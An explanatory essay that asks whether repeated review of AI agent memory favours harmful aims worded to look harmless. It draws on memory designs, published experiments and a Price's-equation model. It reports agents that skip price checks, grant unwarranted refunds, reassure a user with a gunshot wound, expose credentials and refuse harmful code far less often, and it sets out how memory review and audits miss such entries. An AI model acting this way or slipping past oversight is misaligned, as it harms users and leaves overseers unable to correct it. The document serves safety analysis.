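# Human review of AI agent memory as a filter that favors innocuous-looking aims

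## How AI agents store memories and how people review them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a file system, a browser or a mail account, so it can carry out tasks with many steps. By default the model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so developers give agents a memory. This is information that the agent stores in one session and reads in later ones. It may consist of text notes, saved facts about a user, summaries of old conversations, or a notebook that several agents share. Each stored item is called an entry.

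Many memory entries record plain facts. Others carry an aim, meaning anything that steers later behavior toward an outcome, whether or not it is worded as a goal. In a process called review, people, or sometimes a model acting for them, read entries and delete the ones that look wrong. There is an argument that many rounds of review leave behind aims that look harmless, whether or not they are, which would make review a weaker safeguard than it seems. Judging that argument requires knowing what happens to an entry between when an agent writes it and when somebody deletes it.

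### The life of a note

Suppose a shop uses an agent to import its suppliers' prices every night. One night the agent finds forty unusual prices, stops the import and asks the owner for approval. The owner is asleep, so the shop opens with old prices, and in the morning the owner complains in chat. The agent writes an accurate note: "3 June: stopped import to ask about 40 prices. No answer until 07:30. Owner unhappy that shop opened with old prices."

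What happens next depends on the software. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people run on their own machines, is a good example because its makers document each step. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, memory is a folder of plain text files, with "no hidden state" beyond what the agent saves there. The shop's note goes into a file for that day. Before the software compresses a long conversation into a summary, it runs a silent extra turn that reminds the agent to save anything important. When the user starts a new session, the notes from today and yesterday load automatically, and the agent can search older ones by meaning or keyword.

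A background process that OpenClaw calls "dreaming", which is on by default, then sorts the notes. It promotes a note to long-term memory only if the note passes thresholds for its score, how often the agent has recalled it, and how varied the queries that retrieved it were. A model call chooses which entries to merge and which to replace. The result goes into MEMORY.md, a file the agent reads at the start of a session. Our note might become "Stopping the import for approval makes the shop open with old prices", which leaves out the date and the fact that this happened once.

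Some weeks later the agent reads that line, finds another batch of odd prices and lets them through. It notes that the import finished on time. Two entries now support the same conclusion, and the next merge produces "The import runs best without interruptions." Nobody wanted an agent that skips price checks, and no person or model tried to hide one at any step.

Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, divide a memory's life into six phases: writing, storing, retrieving, executing, sharing, and forgetting or rolling back. They note that a summarizer authorized to edit memory can still turn a user's tentative claim into an apparent fact. They also describe an experiment in which agents' notes sometimes stated a claim more confidently than the user had. When the experimenters edited those notes, the agents relied on the claim less in a new session,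 so small changes in a memory's wording can affect behavior.

OpenClaw's makers know about part of this problem. They advise that a note which affects later action should record when it applies, when it expires and on whose authority it rests. The shop's last entry has lost all of those limits. They also say that policy should be enforced by approval settings and sandboxes, not by memory. To prevent loops, OpenClaw marks text recalled from memory and never extracts it as a new memory, so a fact recalled a hundred times is still stored as one fact. This rule would probably not stop the second note in the shop, because that note records a new event, which happened only because the agent had read the first note.

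### The main forms in late 2026

AI agent memory has no standard design. *Agent memory*, from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry body, describes several patterns that developers combine. One question it lists as unsettled is how to delete information after a system has summarized, indexed or shared it.

Consumer assistants mostly combine saved facts with access to old conversations. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT saves details that the user asks it to remember or that it selects itself, and stores them separately from the chats they came from. A newer version keeps a broader summary and updates it continually. Anthropic's assistant, Claude, saves memories during the chat and organizes them by topic, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Claude Cowork, the version that carries out tasks in the cloud, uses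 the same memory, so a remark in a chat can affect a task the user assigns a month later.

Coding agents keep text files alongside the projects they work on. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds. People write CLAUDE.md, which contains instructions such as build commands and project rules. Claude writes "auto memory", which holds debugging insights, habits and preferences it has picked up from corrections. At the start of every session, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the auto memory index, whichever is less. It opens the more detailed files only when it needs them, so an entry in one of those files may go unread for months.

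Larger collections depend on search. OpenClaw's search tool can find notes worded differently from the query, so a person looking through the folder can't easily tell which notes will come up in which situation.

Businesses that run many agents can give them shared memory. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes "memory stores" that hold up to 2,000 text documents each. A session can have up to eight stores attached, and several agents can work on one store at the same time. Unless the developer chooses otherwise, each session can write as well as read. Because of this, Anthropic warns that if an agent processes a hostile web page, the page's instructions may end up in the store, and later sessions will read them as trusted memory. A mistaken lesson can reach later sessions the same way, even if no attacker planted it.

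### How an aim sits in an entry

A reviewer who searches for goals will miss many aims, because few entries look like goals. The shop's aim of keeping the import running could appear in any of these invented forms:

- An instruction: "Do not stop the nightly import to ask questions."
- A plan: "Next session: move price approval to after the import."
- A preference: "Owner prefers to hear about the import only if it fails outright."
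- A lesson learned: "Asking for approval on 3 June cost five hours. Runs without the question finish on time."

All four make the agent more likely to import prices that nobody has checked. The instruction is the easiest to catch. The preference looks like courtesy toward the owner, and a reviewer would have to ask the owner whether it is true. The lesson contains no directive, only a date, a cost and a comparison.

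### Who reviews, and what they see

Ordinary users are the largest group of reviewers. They can open a settings page, read what the assistant has saved, and correct or delete it. These pages vary in completeness. Anthropic says its page lists everything Claude remembers. OpenAI says its memory summary is a high-level view that may omit details, and that the sources shown under a response may not include every factor that shaped it.

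Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested from the outside whether assistants disclose more about a user than their visible memory shows. In June and July 2026 they gave five assistants (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika) conversations by two invented people, each with 83 personal attributes whose values were rare enough that the assistants were unlikely to guess them. They then deleted the chats, left the saved memory in place, and asked about each attribute in turn. On average, the assistants disclosed 21 percentage points more of the attributes than the visible memory showed, with a gap of 31 points for ChatGPT and none for Claude. The study used only two personas on free accounts and tested personal facts such as diet or income, not aims, but the gap matters for review because a reviewer can't delete information that the memory page doesn't list.

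Developers see more of an agent's memory, since a coding agent's files are plain text and Claude Code has a command for browsing and editing them. Anthropic also advises people to periodically review their own instruction files and remove outdated or conflicting rules. In shared stores, every change creates a version that the software attributes to a session, so a developer can see how an entry came about. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* presents this log as a way to trace what an agent learned and where. On Claude's business plans, an employer's account owner can't view or edit a member's individual memories, although data exports contain them, and the system doesn't log a member's own edits.

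Some of the review is automatic. OpenClaw labels each memory entry as coming from the owner, from the agent's own work on what the owner said, from untrusted outside material, or from the system's scaffolding, and uses that label to decide whether the entry can enter long-term memory. It never admits untrusted or system material, and the model can't change a label by rewording the entry. This defends against planted instructions, but the shop's first note would probably pass because it grew out of the owner's own complaint.

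In other systems, a model sorts the memories. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a job, still a research preview, in which Claude reads a memory store together with up to 100 past sessions and writes a new store, merging duplicates, replacing stale entries and adding new insights. The developer can steer what it merges or drops. The job leaves the old store unchanged, so a person can compare the two and discard the new one. Its purpose is more to keep the store tidy than to make it safe, but it is still a form of review because a model reads the entries and drops some of them.

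Finally, people may review memories after something has gone wrong. OpenClaw has a command that removes what the agent learned from chosen sessions, and it can first list what it would delete. This reviewer knows of a bad event and can trace it forward to the entries, while someone browsing a settings page has only the entries.

### What deletion leaves in place

Deleting a memory entry stops the agent from reading that entry again but often leaves its source. If a ChatGPT user deletes a saved memory, old chats still contain the information. If a user deletes the chat instead, both ChatGPT and Claude keep the memories already made from it. OpenAI tells users who want to remove the information completely to delete both the memory and the chats, along with any copies in files or connected apps. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

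Jarin and colleagues tested the most thorough deletion a user can carry out by erasing chats and saved memories, waiting 48 hours and asking again. All five assistants still disclosed something. The average disclosure rate across question types ranged from about 2% for Claude to about 18% for ChatGPT. Gemini's option for deleting all memories was missing when they tried it, so its rate of just under 4% reflects a weaker deletion. Anthropic has since moved most users to a new memory design, so Claude's figure may no longer hold.

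Copies of a memory and entries derived from it are harder to delete than the source. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* describes a clean-up command that follows recorded links from a chosen session to the entries that came from it. If a merged entry has even one parent in that session, the command deletes the whole entry. It does not reach untracked paraphrases, original transcripts or other agents' stores, and it doesn't delete an agent's freeform edits merely because they came from the chosen session. OpenClaw warns that even if a check after the clean-up finds nothing more, related material may remain.

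Lin and colleagues report an experiment in which an agent distilled reusable skills from its own past work over several rounds, and some of the early skills were harmful. Removing those skills recovered little of the performance the agent had lost. Removing every later skill that descended from them recovered more, but not all of it. The experiment measured task performance, and the harmful skills had not been worded to get past anyone. Still, it shows that a deleted entry can keep influencing an agent through later entries that are worded differently.

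Shared stores at least make mistakes reversible if somebody notices them. Anthropic keeps old versions of an entry for at least 30 days, even after somebody deletes the entry, and a developer can write an earlier version back.

### The argument in four premises

An entry is conspicuous if the reviewer in use is likely to flag it, and innocuous-looking if that reviewer is unlikely to. Both terms describe how an entry appears to a particular reviewer, not whether it is harmful.

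1. Reviewers judge entries by how they look.
2. How an entry looks and what harm it does can come apart.
3. Agents copy the entries that survive, in merges, summaries and new notes, and the copies vary.
4. So wording that passes review spreads, and over many rounds it gets better at passing.

Concealment can grow in an agent's memory without anyone intending it. This differs from scheming, in which an AI deliberately hides its aims from its overseers so that it can pursue them later. Suppose that fifty shops run the import agent on one shared memory store. Some of the agents write "Skip approval for price changes", others "Approvals slow the import", and others "The import runs best without interruptions". The reviewer deletes the first kind of note, hesitates over the second and keeps the third, so the next merge combines mostly notes of the third kind. After a year the store looks clean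 but the agents skip the checks anyway, though none of them chose its wording with the reviewer in mind.

This is an argument rather than a reported finding, since none of the studies or manuals above records the whole sequence in a working system. They do establish that agents rewrite their entries, that the rewriting can change how an agent behaves, and that deleting an entry leaves the entries derived from it in place. Other parts are open. The fourth premise assumes that a copy keeps whatever got its source past the reviewer, but a merge that rewords everything might lose it. The first premise doesn't hold for a gate that judges entries by their origin. The makers also document the controls but not how often people use them. If people rarely delete entries, review has little effect on what the store contains, and a store full of risky entries would still look risky.

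## Why a memory can look harmless and still do harm

A reviewer who deletes an entry because it looks wrong is guessing from its appearance that it is harmful. The argument about review depends on the claims that reviewers do rely on appearance and that appearance can mislead them. Four hypothetical entries from the shop's import agent show how such guesses can turn out.

| | Does harm | Does no harm |
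|---|---|---|
| **Conspicuous** | "Skip approval for price changes." | "Kill the orphaned children before the import, then destroy the old keys." |
| **Innocuous-looking** | "The import runs best without interruptions." | "Supplier B sends its price list as a spreadsheet." |

The alarming note describes routine maintenance. Programmers call a leftover process an orphaned child, and the old keys are expired passwords that one program used to log in to another. A programmer would keep the note, but a shop owner who doesn't program would probably delete it at once, and the agent would then leave leftover processes running.

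Whether a memory entry does harm depends on the circumstances. Suppose an agent that imports a shop's prices has saved the entry "The import runs best without interruptions." The entry is harmless if a second program checks every price before it reaches the tills, but without that program it lets bad prices through. A reviewer who sees only the entry can't tell whether the shop has such a program.

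In most memory stores, notes that look bad are probably somewhat more likely to do harm, which is why deleting them helps at all. The argument requires only that entries like the one about interruptions keep appearing and that reviewers usually leave them in place.

### Ordinary notes that cause violations

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent becomes less safe as it accumulates ordinary memories that no attacker has touched. Counting violations over time wouldn't answer that. When they ran an email agent through a mailbox from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, the number of violations grew both with and without memory, because the emails became more numerous and more sensitive as the company failed.

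The researchers kept the test emails fixed and varied only the memory. They filled the agent's memory by replaying the first part of a stream of emails, then gave the agent 40 test emails, called probes. The agent could read its memory during the test but couldn't add to it. They then rebuilt the memory from a stretch of the stream 200 interactions longer and reused the same probes. They also gave each probe to the same model with no memory. They counted a violation as memory-induced only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without memory was safe, and they could trace the unsafe content to an entry the agent had retrieved.

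The streams came from a simulated medical practice and a simulated university registrar's office, with about 4,000 interactions each, and from real Enron mailboxes. The eight memory designs ranged from a buffer that holds only the latest items to a tree that folds notes into broader summaries. Violations generally rose as memory grew. On the two simulated streams, designs that search widely through old notes reached violation rates of about 30% to 50%, while the buffer stayed at roughly 10% to 20%. Enron rates were lower but followed the same pattern. Shuffling the emails changed the size of the effect for some designs but did not remove it, so the amount of stored material seems to matter more than its order.

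These rates overstate how often an agent would go wrong in normal use. The probes came from emails that had already caused a violation in at least one design during a pilot run. A random sample of emails showed the same rise, but at lower rates. The model that judged the answers also flagged too many violations. A human annotator checked 855 pairs of answers and confirmed only 81 of the 161 cases that the judge had labeled memory-induced. The annotator confirmed fewer than a third of such cases on the registrar stream.

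Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the judge's errors raise every rate equally and so can't create a trend. This is convincing for most of the errors, but less so for the 26 cases in which the judge mistook a person's own data for somebody else's, because a fuller memory gives the agent more of that person's data to repeat. The upward trend is probably real, but its steepness is uncertain.

In one example, a summarizer read two authorized emails, one giving employee A £15,000 in severance and the other giving employee B £25,000, and stored the severance range for European staff. When employee C asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000. The stored summary was accurate, and nothing in it would have alarmed a reviewer. It did harm only when the agent used it to answer employee C.

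But the severance summary records a fact, not an aim. It supplies a number at a bad moment but doesn't steer the agent toward paying anybody £20,000. Most of the violations in the office streams were similar, involving leaked details, outdated facts and promises the agent had no authority to make. They support the claim that a harmless-looking memory can do harm, but only for facts, and the argument about review is about aims.

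A second experiment in the same study comes closer, because the entry at fault was a plan. The researchers gave 20 software tasks to agents on two platforms, OpenClaw and the similar SeClaw. In one case, an agent had written itself a note on how to run a health check, and following that note in a later session could expose login credentials. They left the note unchanged and added up to 20,000 tokens (roughly 15,000 words) of unrelated, routine developer conversation to the agent's memory.

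The risky note stayed the same in each case, and only the material around it changed. With no added material, none of the seven combinations of model and platform exposed anything. With 20,000 tokens added, they exposed credentials in 10% to 35% of the tasks, and no agent ever flagged the problem. With only 20 tasks, one case changes a rate by five percentage points, and the rates of two combinations fell slightly between the last two lengths. The overall increase is stronger evidence, because all seven combinations started at zero and ended above it.

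### Lessons that work as aims

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated customer-service agent that stored its past actions along with customers' ratings. The agent behaved well for the first 50 rounds. Then it granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and adopted the rule that refunds bring high ratings. By round 60, its performance on ten test requests had collapsed. The memory of that refund would have looked harmless to a reviewer because it recorded a satisfied customer.

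They also wrote 40 cases by hand, covering sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave an agent a history of actions and feedback, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of the cases, leading models of the time, such as GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did what had earned good feedback before, even though it hurt the user or the business. Without the history, none of the seven models tested did so in any case. In one medical case where reassurance had earned good ratings, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing.

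These histories record what happened and how people rated it, as the shop's "lesson learned" does. They contain no instruction to give refunds or ignore wounds, so the models supplied the rule themselves. The experiment shows that a plain record can act as an aim, but not how often agents write such records in ordinary use. The researchers wrote the 40 histories so that a tempting shortcut was available, the models are now more than a year old, and nobody asked a reviewer to inspect the entries.

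The effect can also spread beyond the subject of the notes. In the same study, a coding agent worked through a standard set of software problems for three rounds and distilled strategies from its own attempts. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% before this process to 54.4% when it was given the strategies.

### How well reviewers judge entries

A careful reviewer can look beyond a memory's wording to the events behind it. The shop's owner could open the log for 3 June and ask whether one bad night justifies a general rule. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) tested model reviewers under roughly those conditions. Their framework, DERIVAUDIT, required the reviewers to decide whether the history of an interaction supported an agent's proposed memory.

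The main test used 391 real memory writes, of which 313 had support in the history and 78 did not. Three openly available models reviewed them, sometimes seeing only the passages the writer had cited and sometimes seeing other passages from the history as well. In one setting, the reviewer checked each part of the memory's meaning separately.

Depending on the model and method, the reviewing models admitted between 59% and just under 90% of unsupported memories and 84% to 97% of supported ones. Gemma, at its best, told the two apart fairly well. Qwen admitted about 90% of supported memories and 77% to 85% of unsupported ones, so lack of support barely reduced a memory's chance of being admitted. Showing the models more history helped them keep sound memories with incomplete citations, but it also led two of the three to admit more unsupported memories.

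A memory such as "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" needs evidence of the move, the job and the causal link between them. In a controlled experiment, Liu and Zhao built cases in which the history contained plausible pieces but nothing to connect them. Reviewers accepted 65% to 88% of these false combinations, but only 0% to 10% when irrelevant history replaced the plausible pieces. This suggests that the pieces made the unsupported link look sound.

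The shop's notes have the same structure. A request for approval did delay the import, and the owner was unhappy, but nothing on record shows that the shop would do better without approvals. A reviewer who checks the note against the log will find the date, the delay and the complaint, and may well be satisfied.

Stricter review can also keep out sound memories. When Liu and Zhao asked reviewers to confirm four extra details about a sound memory, all of them true, the share of sound memories that Gemma admitted fell from 93% to 3%, and Llama's fell from 97% to 36%. Qwen's hardly changed. A shop with a reviewer as strict as Gemma or Llama would lose most of what its agent had correctly learned.

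DERIVAUDIT tests whether a memory has support, not whether it does harm. An agent may wrongly believe that a customer prefers email and cause no trouble, while the accurate severance range led to an unauthorized promise. Still, the reviewers often failed at checking claims against a record, which should be easier than predicting what a claim will make an agent do later.

Research on planted entries suggests that automated auditors have a similar weakness. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, observe that some harmful entries look like normal context until an agent uses them. In tests by Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, agents still went wrong in 58% to 79% of cases after a filter had deleted the entries that most contradicted their neighbors. When the auditors also replayed failures without each entry, the rate was 0% to 10%. These entries were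 designed to do damage, so the figures show a weakness in auditors, not how often agents write harmful entries unprompted.

None of these experiments measured how well people review memory. Research on visual search suggests one reason to expect trouble, which is that people who seldom find anything tend to stop looking sooner. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* that people looking for a target among cluttered objects missed it far more often when it was rarely there than when it appeared half the time.

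An owner who has opened the memory page fifty times and found nothing wrong is in a similar position. The effect may not be as large for the owner, because reading a list of notes differs from scanning an image. If it is, each bad entry the owner deletes makes the remaining ones rarer and therefore harder to catch.

### Harmless-looking training data

Data can look far more innocent than any of these notes and still change a model. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. In their experiment, a model told to love cats continues lists of three-digit numbers. The experimenters discard any output containing anything but numbers, then train a second copy of the model on the rest. The second copy names cats as its favorite animal more often than it did before the training, though a reviewer could not have found that preference by reading the numbers.

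The effect is real, but it depends on the training method and the context. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect in open models depended on LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the whole model. It vanished when they trained the whole model. After one LoRA training run, a model named wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 13% when given none, close to its original 9%.

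Later work suggests that "artifact" is too dismissive. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences passed between copies of a small model in all eight new training tasks tested. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the effect to more serious traits, including a tendency to hack when working as an agent, but notes that the effect is still sensitive to the exact setup.

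Readable facts that are individually harmless can also cause harm in combination. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., December 2025) reports training a model on harmless biographical details, none of which identified anyone by itself. Together the details fitted Adolf Hitler, and the model took on his persona, along with attitudes that none of the details mentioned. A reviewer approving the facts one at a time would have had no reason to reject any of them.

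These results are all about training, which changes the model itself. An agent that reads a note at the start of a session is still the same model, so the results would apply directly to agent memory only if a developer trained a later model on the notes.

The evidence for a similar effect from reading alone is thin. In *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, Velmurugan (2026) used models without training them further. He measured how strongly a prompt about loving an animal made a model favor a given number, and how strongly a prompt about loving that number made it favor the animal. The average correlation between the two was only about 0.1 in two Llama models, and two small Qwen models showed no positive correlation. If a memory entry steers an agent, it therefore almost certainly does so through its meaning, which a reviewer can also read for.

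### The same-reader objection

The best objection to the whole argument is that the reviewer and the later agent read the same words. If "The import runs best without interruptions" is so mild that the reviewer sees no harm in it, the agent may see no reason in it to stop checking prices. If the agent can infer that it should skip the checks, a reviewer should be able to infer that too, particularly when the reviewer is another copy of the same model. Entries would then pass review only if they were too weak to influence the agent, and a memory full of such entries would mean that the review had worked, however suspicious the memory's history.

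Some evidence favors the objection. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of bad advice about finance or extreme sports and then asked it 64 questions, many on unrelated subjects. When the advice appeared as documents to consult, fewer than 1% of the answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed harmful advice or values. If openly harmful text can affect a model so little, a polite remark about interruptions might not affect it at all.

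The other half of that experiment weakens the objection. When the same advice appeared as a pattern of answers for the model to continue, the rate of misaligned answers was 30 to 32 percentage points higher. With the finance documents, adding an instruction to continue in the same style raised the rate from 0% to 68%. Only the role of the advice in the prompt had changed. Several other models showed no such gap, so this is a weakness of only some models. For those models, a reviewer can't judge a memory entry's effect from its wording on a settings page, because the page doesn't show whether the agent will treat the entry as background or as its own way of working.

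The agent also has context that the reviewer lacks. The owner reads the note about interruptions when no import is running, but the agent reads it when forty odd prices are waiting and the shop opens in five hours. Similarly, the severance summary looked harmless until employee C wrote in.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues provide some support for this reply. They built a monitor that compares each incoming request with the entries the agent has retrieved for it, before the agent answers. On the two simulated streams, it caught at least 97% of the violations that their judge had labeled memory-induced, though with many false alarms. Comparing the entry with the request therefore revealed much of the danger. So this reply is a criticism of reviewing entries in isolation, as most people do, and a reviewer who imagined the right request might do much better.

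Memory entries can also cause harm together that none causes alone. The credential experiment is the clearest case, since the agent's note caused no exposure until routine conversation surrounded it. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that the conversation diluted the agent's safety instructions and made talk of credentials seem normal. The experiment therefore shows that a reviewer can't calculate a memory's risk by adding up the risks of its entries. It doesn't show that mild notes combine into a strong aim, because the added conversation contained no hidden parts of a plan. The persona result does show innocent pieces combining, but only through training.

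The strongest reply is that a note doesn't have to contain an entire aim if the agent reading it is already inclined to supply the rest. Agents are built to finish tasks and satisfy users, so a line that associates approvals with delay and complaint strengthens an inclination the shop's agent already has. The owner doesn't share that inclination and reads the line as a remark about scheduling. The refund agent turned a record of one happy customer into a policy of its own. When Shao and colleagues told models that their memories were for reference only and that they must decide independently, the average rate of harmful choices fell from 71.8% to 51.4%, so most of the effect remained despite the explicit warning.

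The later agent sometimes reads a different version of a memory from the one the reviewer approved. Liu and Zhao followed memories through repeated rounds of rewriting and tracked changes in whether they described an event as planned, uncertain or accomplished. With Gemma as the writer, such changes affected 16% of memories at first and 78% by the fourth round. The memories and settings also differed between rounds, so rewriting may not account for the whole increase. Still, a tentative note could become a firm one after it passes review, and the agent will read the firm version unless somebody reviews it again.

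The objection therefore fails as a general rule, although it still limits which aims could survive in mild wording. None of these studies ran the direct test, which would show the same entries to reviewers and to working agents, then compare how often reviewers flag each entry with how much it changes the agents' behavior. Until somebody does, the danger is most credible for aims that agents already lean toward, such as finishing on time, avoiding complaints and earning good ratings. For an aim they don't already lean toward, such as sending every order to one supplier, the entry would probably have to name the supplier, and a reviewer could see that.

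## When repeated deletion becomes selection

Deleting entries from a memory store changes its contents even if nobody rewrites a word. Deletion alone is filtering, which removes some entries and creates nothing new. It becomes selection when the entries vary, survive unequally and leave copies. Traits that help entries survive then become more common and can become more refined over successive rounds. The argument about review depends on selection, because filtering alone can't produce aims that look more innocent than any the agents originally wrote. A worked example with invented numbers shows what filtering does alone and what copying adds.

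### One review of 1,000 entries

Suppose the fifty shops' shared store holds 1,000 entries, 100 of them harmful. A reviewer reads them all once and deletes 5% of the harmless entries, 90% of the conspicuous harmful ones, and 10% of the harmful ones that look innocuous.

| | Before review | Deleted | After review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless** | 900 | 45 | 855 |
| **Harmful, conspicuous** | 60 | 54 | 6 |
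| **Harmful, innocuous-looking** | 40 | 4 | 36 |

The review reduces harmful entries from 100 to 42, and from 10% of the store to less than 5%. But the share of harmful entries that look innocuous rises from 40% to 86%, even though their number falls from 40 to 36 and none of the 36 has been reworded. An inspector who saw only the 42 remaining harmful entries might wrongly conclude that the agents had learned to hide their aims.

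### Where a sensible reviewer stops

The reviewer could catch more of those 36 by deleting more freely, but every wrong deletion removes something useful to the agent. If M is the loss from missing a harmful entry, W is the loss from deleting a harmless one, and p is the probability that an entry is harmful, then deleting the entry has the lower expected loss when pM > (1 − p)W, or equivalently when p > W / (W + M). If a miss is as bad as four wrong deletions, the reviewer should delete any entry with more than a 20% chance of being harmful.

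The chance that a flagged entry is harmful depends on how the entry looks and on how common harmful entries are in the store (the base rate). In the first review, the reviewer flags 58 harmful entries and 45 harmless ones, so a flagged entry has a 56% chance of being harmful and deleting it makes sense. If the same reviewer checks the remaining 897 entries in the same way, they will flag about 9 harmful entries and 43 harmless ones. A flagged entry then has only a 17% chance of being harmful, which is below the threshold. Unless something else distinguishes the worst of the flagged entries, even a tireless reviewer should stop here, with nearly all of the innocuous-looking harmful entries still in the store.

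A stricter first review might catch more innocuous-looking entries but also delete more harmless ones. If it caught half of the innocuous-looking entries, 20 instead of 4, but deleted 30% of the harmless ones, 270 instead of 45, each of the 16 extra catches would mean losing about 14 useful entries. That may be worthwhile for a note that exposes passwords, but not for one that occasionally lets a wrong price through on a crate of lemons. Some of the strict reviewers in Liu and Zhao's tests struck a much worse balance, rejecting almost every sound memory.

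Careless reviewers leave harmful entries behind, but even a reviewer who weighs the tradeoffs correctly will tolerate some, mostly those that look harmless.

### More rounds, and fresh entries

If the reviewer repeats the review at the same three deletion rates and no new entries are added, the conspicuous harmful entries are gone after five rounds, while about 24 of the 40 innocuous-looking ones remain. These make up close to 100% of the remaining harmful entries, though their number falls with each review. It would take about 35 reviews to reduce them to one, and by then the reviewer would also have deleted about 750 of the 900 harmless entries.

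Agents keep writing to memory as they work, so suppose that between reviews they add ten harmful entries that look innocuous and ten that are conspicuous. The stock of each kind settles where deletions balance additions. If the agents add s entries of one kind per round and a fraction v survives each review, the long-run stock just after a review is sv / (1 − v). This gives 90 innocuous-looking entries and about 1.1 conspicuous ones, a ratio of 81 to 1.

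The ratio is so lopsided because two effects multiply. An innocuous-looking entry is nine times as likely to get through any one review, and it lasts for about ten reviews, while a conspicuous one lasts for little more than one. A count made just before a review, after the new entries had arrived, would give 100 innocuous-looking entries to 11 conspicuous ones instead.

This is still only filtering. The agents keep writing both kinds of entry in equal numbers, and the harmless-looking entries in the store are no better disguised than new ones of that kind. An 81 to 1 ratio of harmful entries that look harmless to ones that look harmful therefore isn't evidence that anything has evolved. The review still does a lot of good, because without it the number of harmful entries would grow by 20 per round without limit.

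### What copying adds

In the shops, agents read old entries and write new ones based on them. Suppose each entry that survives one review has become c entries, on average, by the next review, counting the original. A kind of entry grows in number only if c times its survival rate is greater than 1. This requires c to exceed 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11, for innocuous-looking harmful entries and 10 for conspicuous ones.

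If every ten entries become twelve between reviews, the number of innocuous-looking harmful entries grows by 8% per round and doubles in nine rounds, while the number of conspicuous ones shrinks by 88% per round. Review held the total down in the filtering case, but at these rates it no longer does.

But harmless entries leave copies too. At the same rate of copying, they grow by 14% per round, so the harmful ones become a smaller part of the store even while their number doubles. To increase their share, the innocuous-looking harmful entries need to leave only about 6% more copies per round than harmless entries do. Frequent recall could provide that advantage. OpenClaw's thresholds for long-term memory, for instance, favor notes that agents recall often. A line about interruptions is relevant to every night's import, while a line about Supplier B's spreadsheet matters only when Supplier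 B sends one. In a store with a size limit, a small advantage of this kind could decide which entries stay.

If agents copy memory entries exactly, deletion only changes the proportions of existing wordings. It can refine them only if some copies differ from their source. Suppose the reviewer deletes "Approvals slow the import" half the time. An agent that summarizes this entry might write "Approvals badly delay the import" one night and "Imports go smoothly when left alone" another. The milder version is more likely to survive and become the source for the next summary, which may be milder again. After enough rounds, the memory store could contain wordings that get past the reviewer more reliably than anything an agent would have written from scratch.

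### Lewontin's conditions and Price's equation

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions that don't depend on genes. Individuals must vary, different variants must survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring must resemble their parents in whatever causes those differences. Anything that meets all three can evolve by selection, whether it is a gene, a cell or a population. The filtered memory store with a fresh supply of entries meets only the first two, because its new entries are not derived from the old ones.

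Also in 1970, George Price published *Selection and Covariance*, which gives the size of the change. Price's equation applies to the average of any measurable trait over one round. In words, the change in the average has two parts. One comes from the trait's connection with survival and copying, and the other from differences between parents and their copies. In symbols:

w̄ · Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w · Δz)

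Here z is an entry's conspicuousness and w is the number of copies it leaves in the next round. A bar marks an average over all entries, so Δz̄ is the change in average conspicuousness. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which is negative if conspicuous entries leave fewer copies. Δz is the difference in conspicuousness between an entry and its copies, and E(w · Δz) is the average of that difference, weighted by the number of copies each entry leaves.

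For example, three wordings from the shops are equally common. "Skip approval for price changes" has a conspicuousness of 1 and a survival rate of 0.1. "Approvals slow the import" has 0.5 for both. "The import runs best without interruptions" has a conspicuousness of 0 and a survival rate of 0.9. Both measures average 0.5.

The covariance is the average of the products minus the product of the averages, which is 0.117 − 0.25 = −0.133. If the survivors pass to the next round unchanged, the second term is zero. Dividing −0.133 by the average survival of 0.5 gives a change of −0.27, so average conspicuousness falls from 0.50 to 0.23 in one review.

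Now suppose that re-summarizing moves every surviving entry halfway back to 0.50. The blunt instruction falls to 0.75, and the remark about interruptions rises to 0.25. Because far more of the mild entries survived, most of the movement is upward. The second term is 0.067, which adds 0.13 after division by 0.5, so the average ends at 0.37 and rewording has reversed half the effect of deletion.

Further rounds make the difference much larger. If survival keeps falling in a straight line as conspicuousness rises, the averages run as follows.

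| Reviews so far | Exact copies | Copies reworded halfway to 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.46 |

The mildest wording takes over when entries are copied exactly. If merging rewords them, the average drops once and then climbs back, because each summary makes the entries more alike and the reviewer has less difference to act on. A steady supply of new variation would keep the average somewhat below 0.50, but the large drop would not recur. Whether repeated review leads to disguise therefore depends heavily on how merging changes the wording.

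### Whether agent memory meets the conditions

Entries clearly vary. Agents word the same lesson in different ways, and the same agent may do so on different nights.

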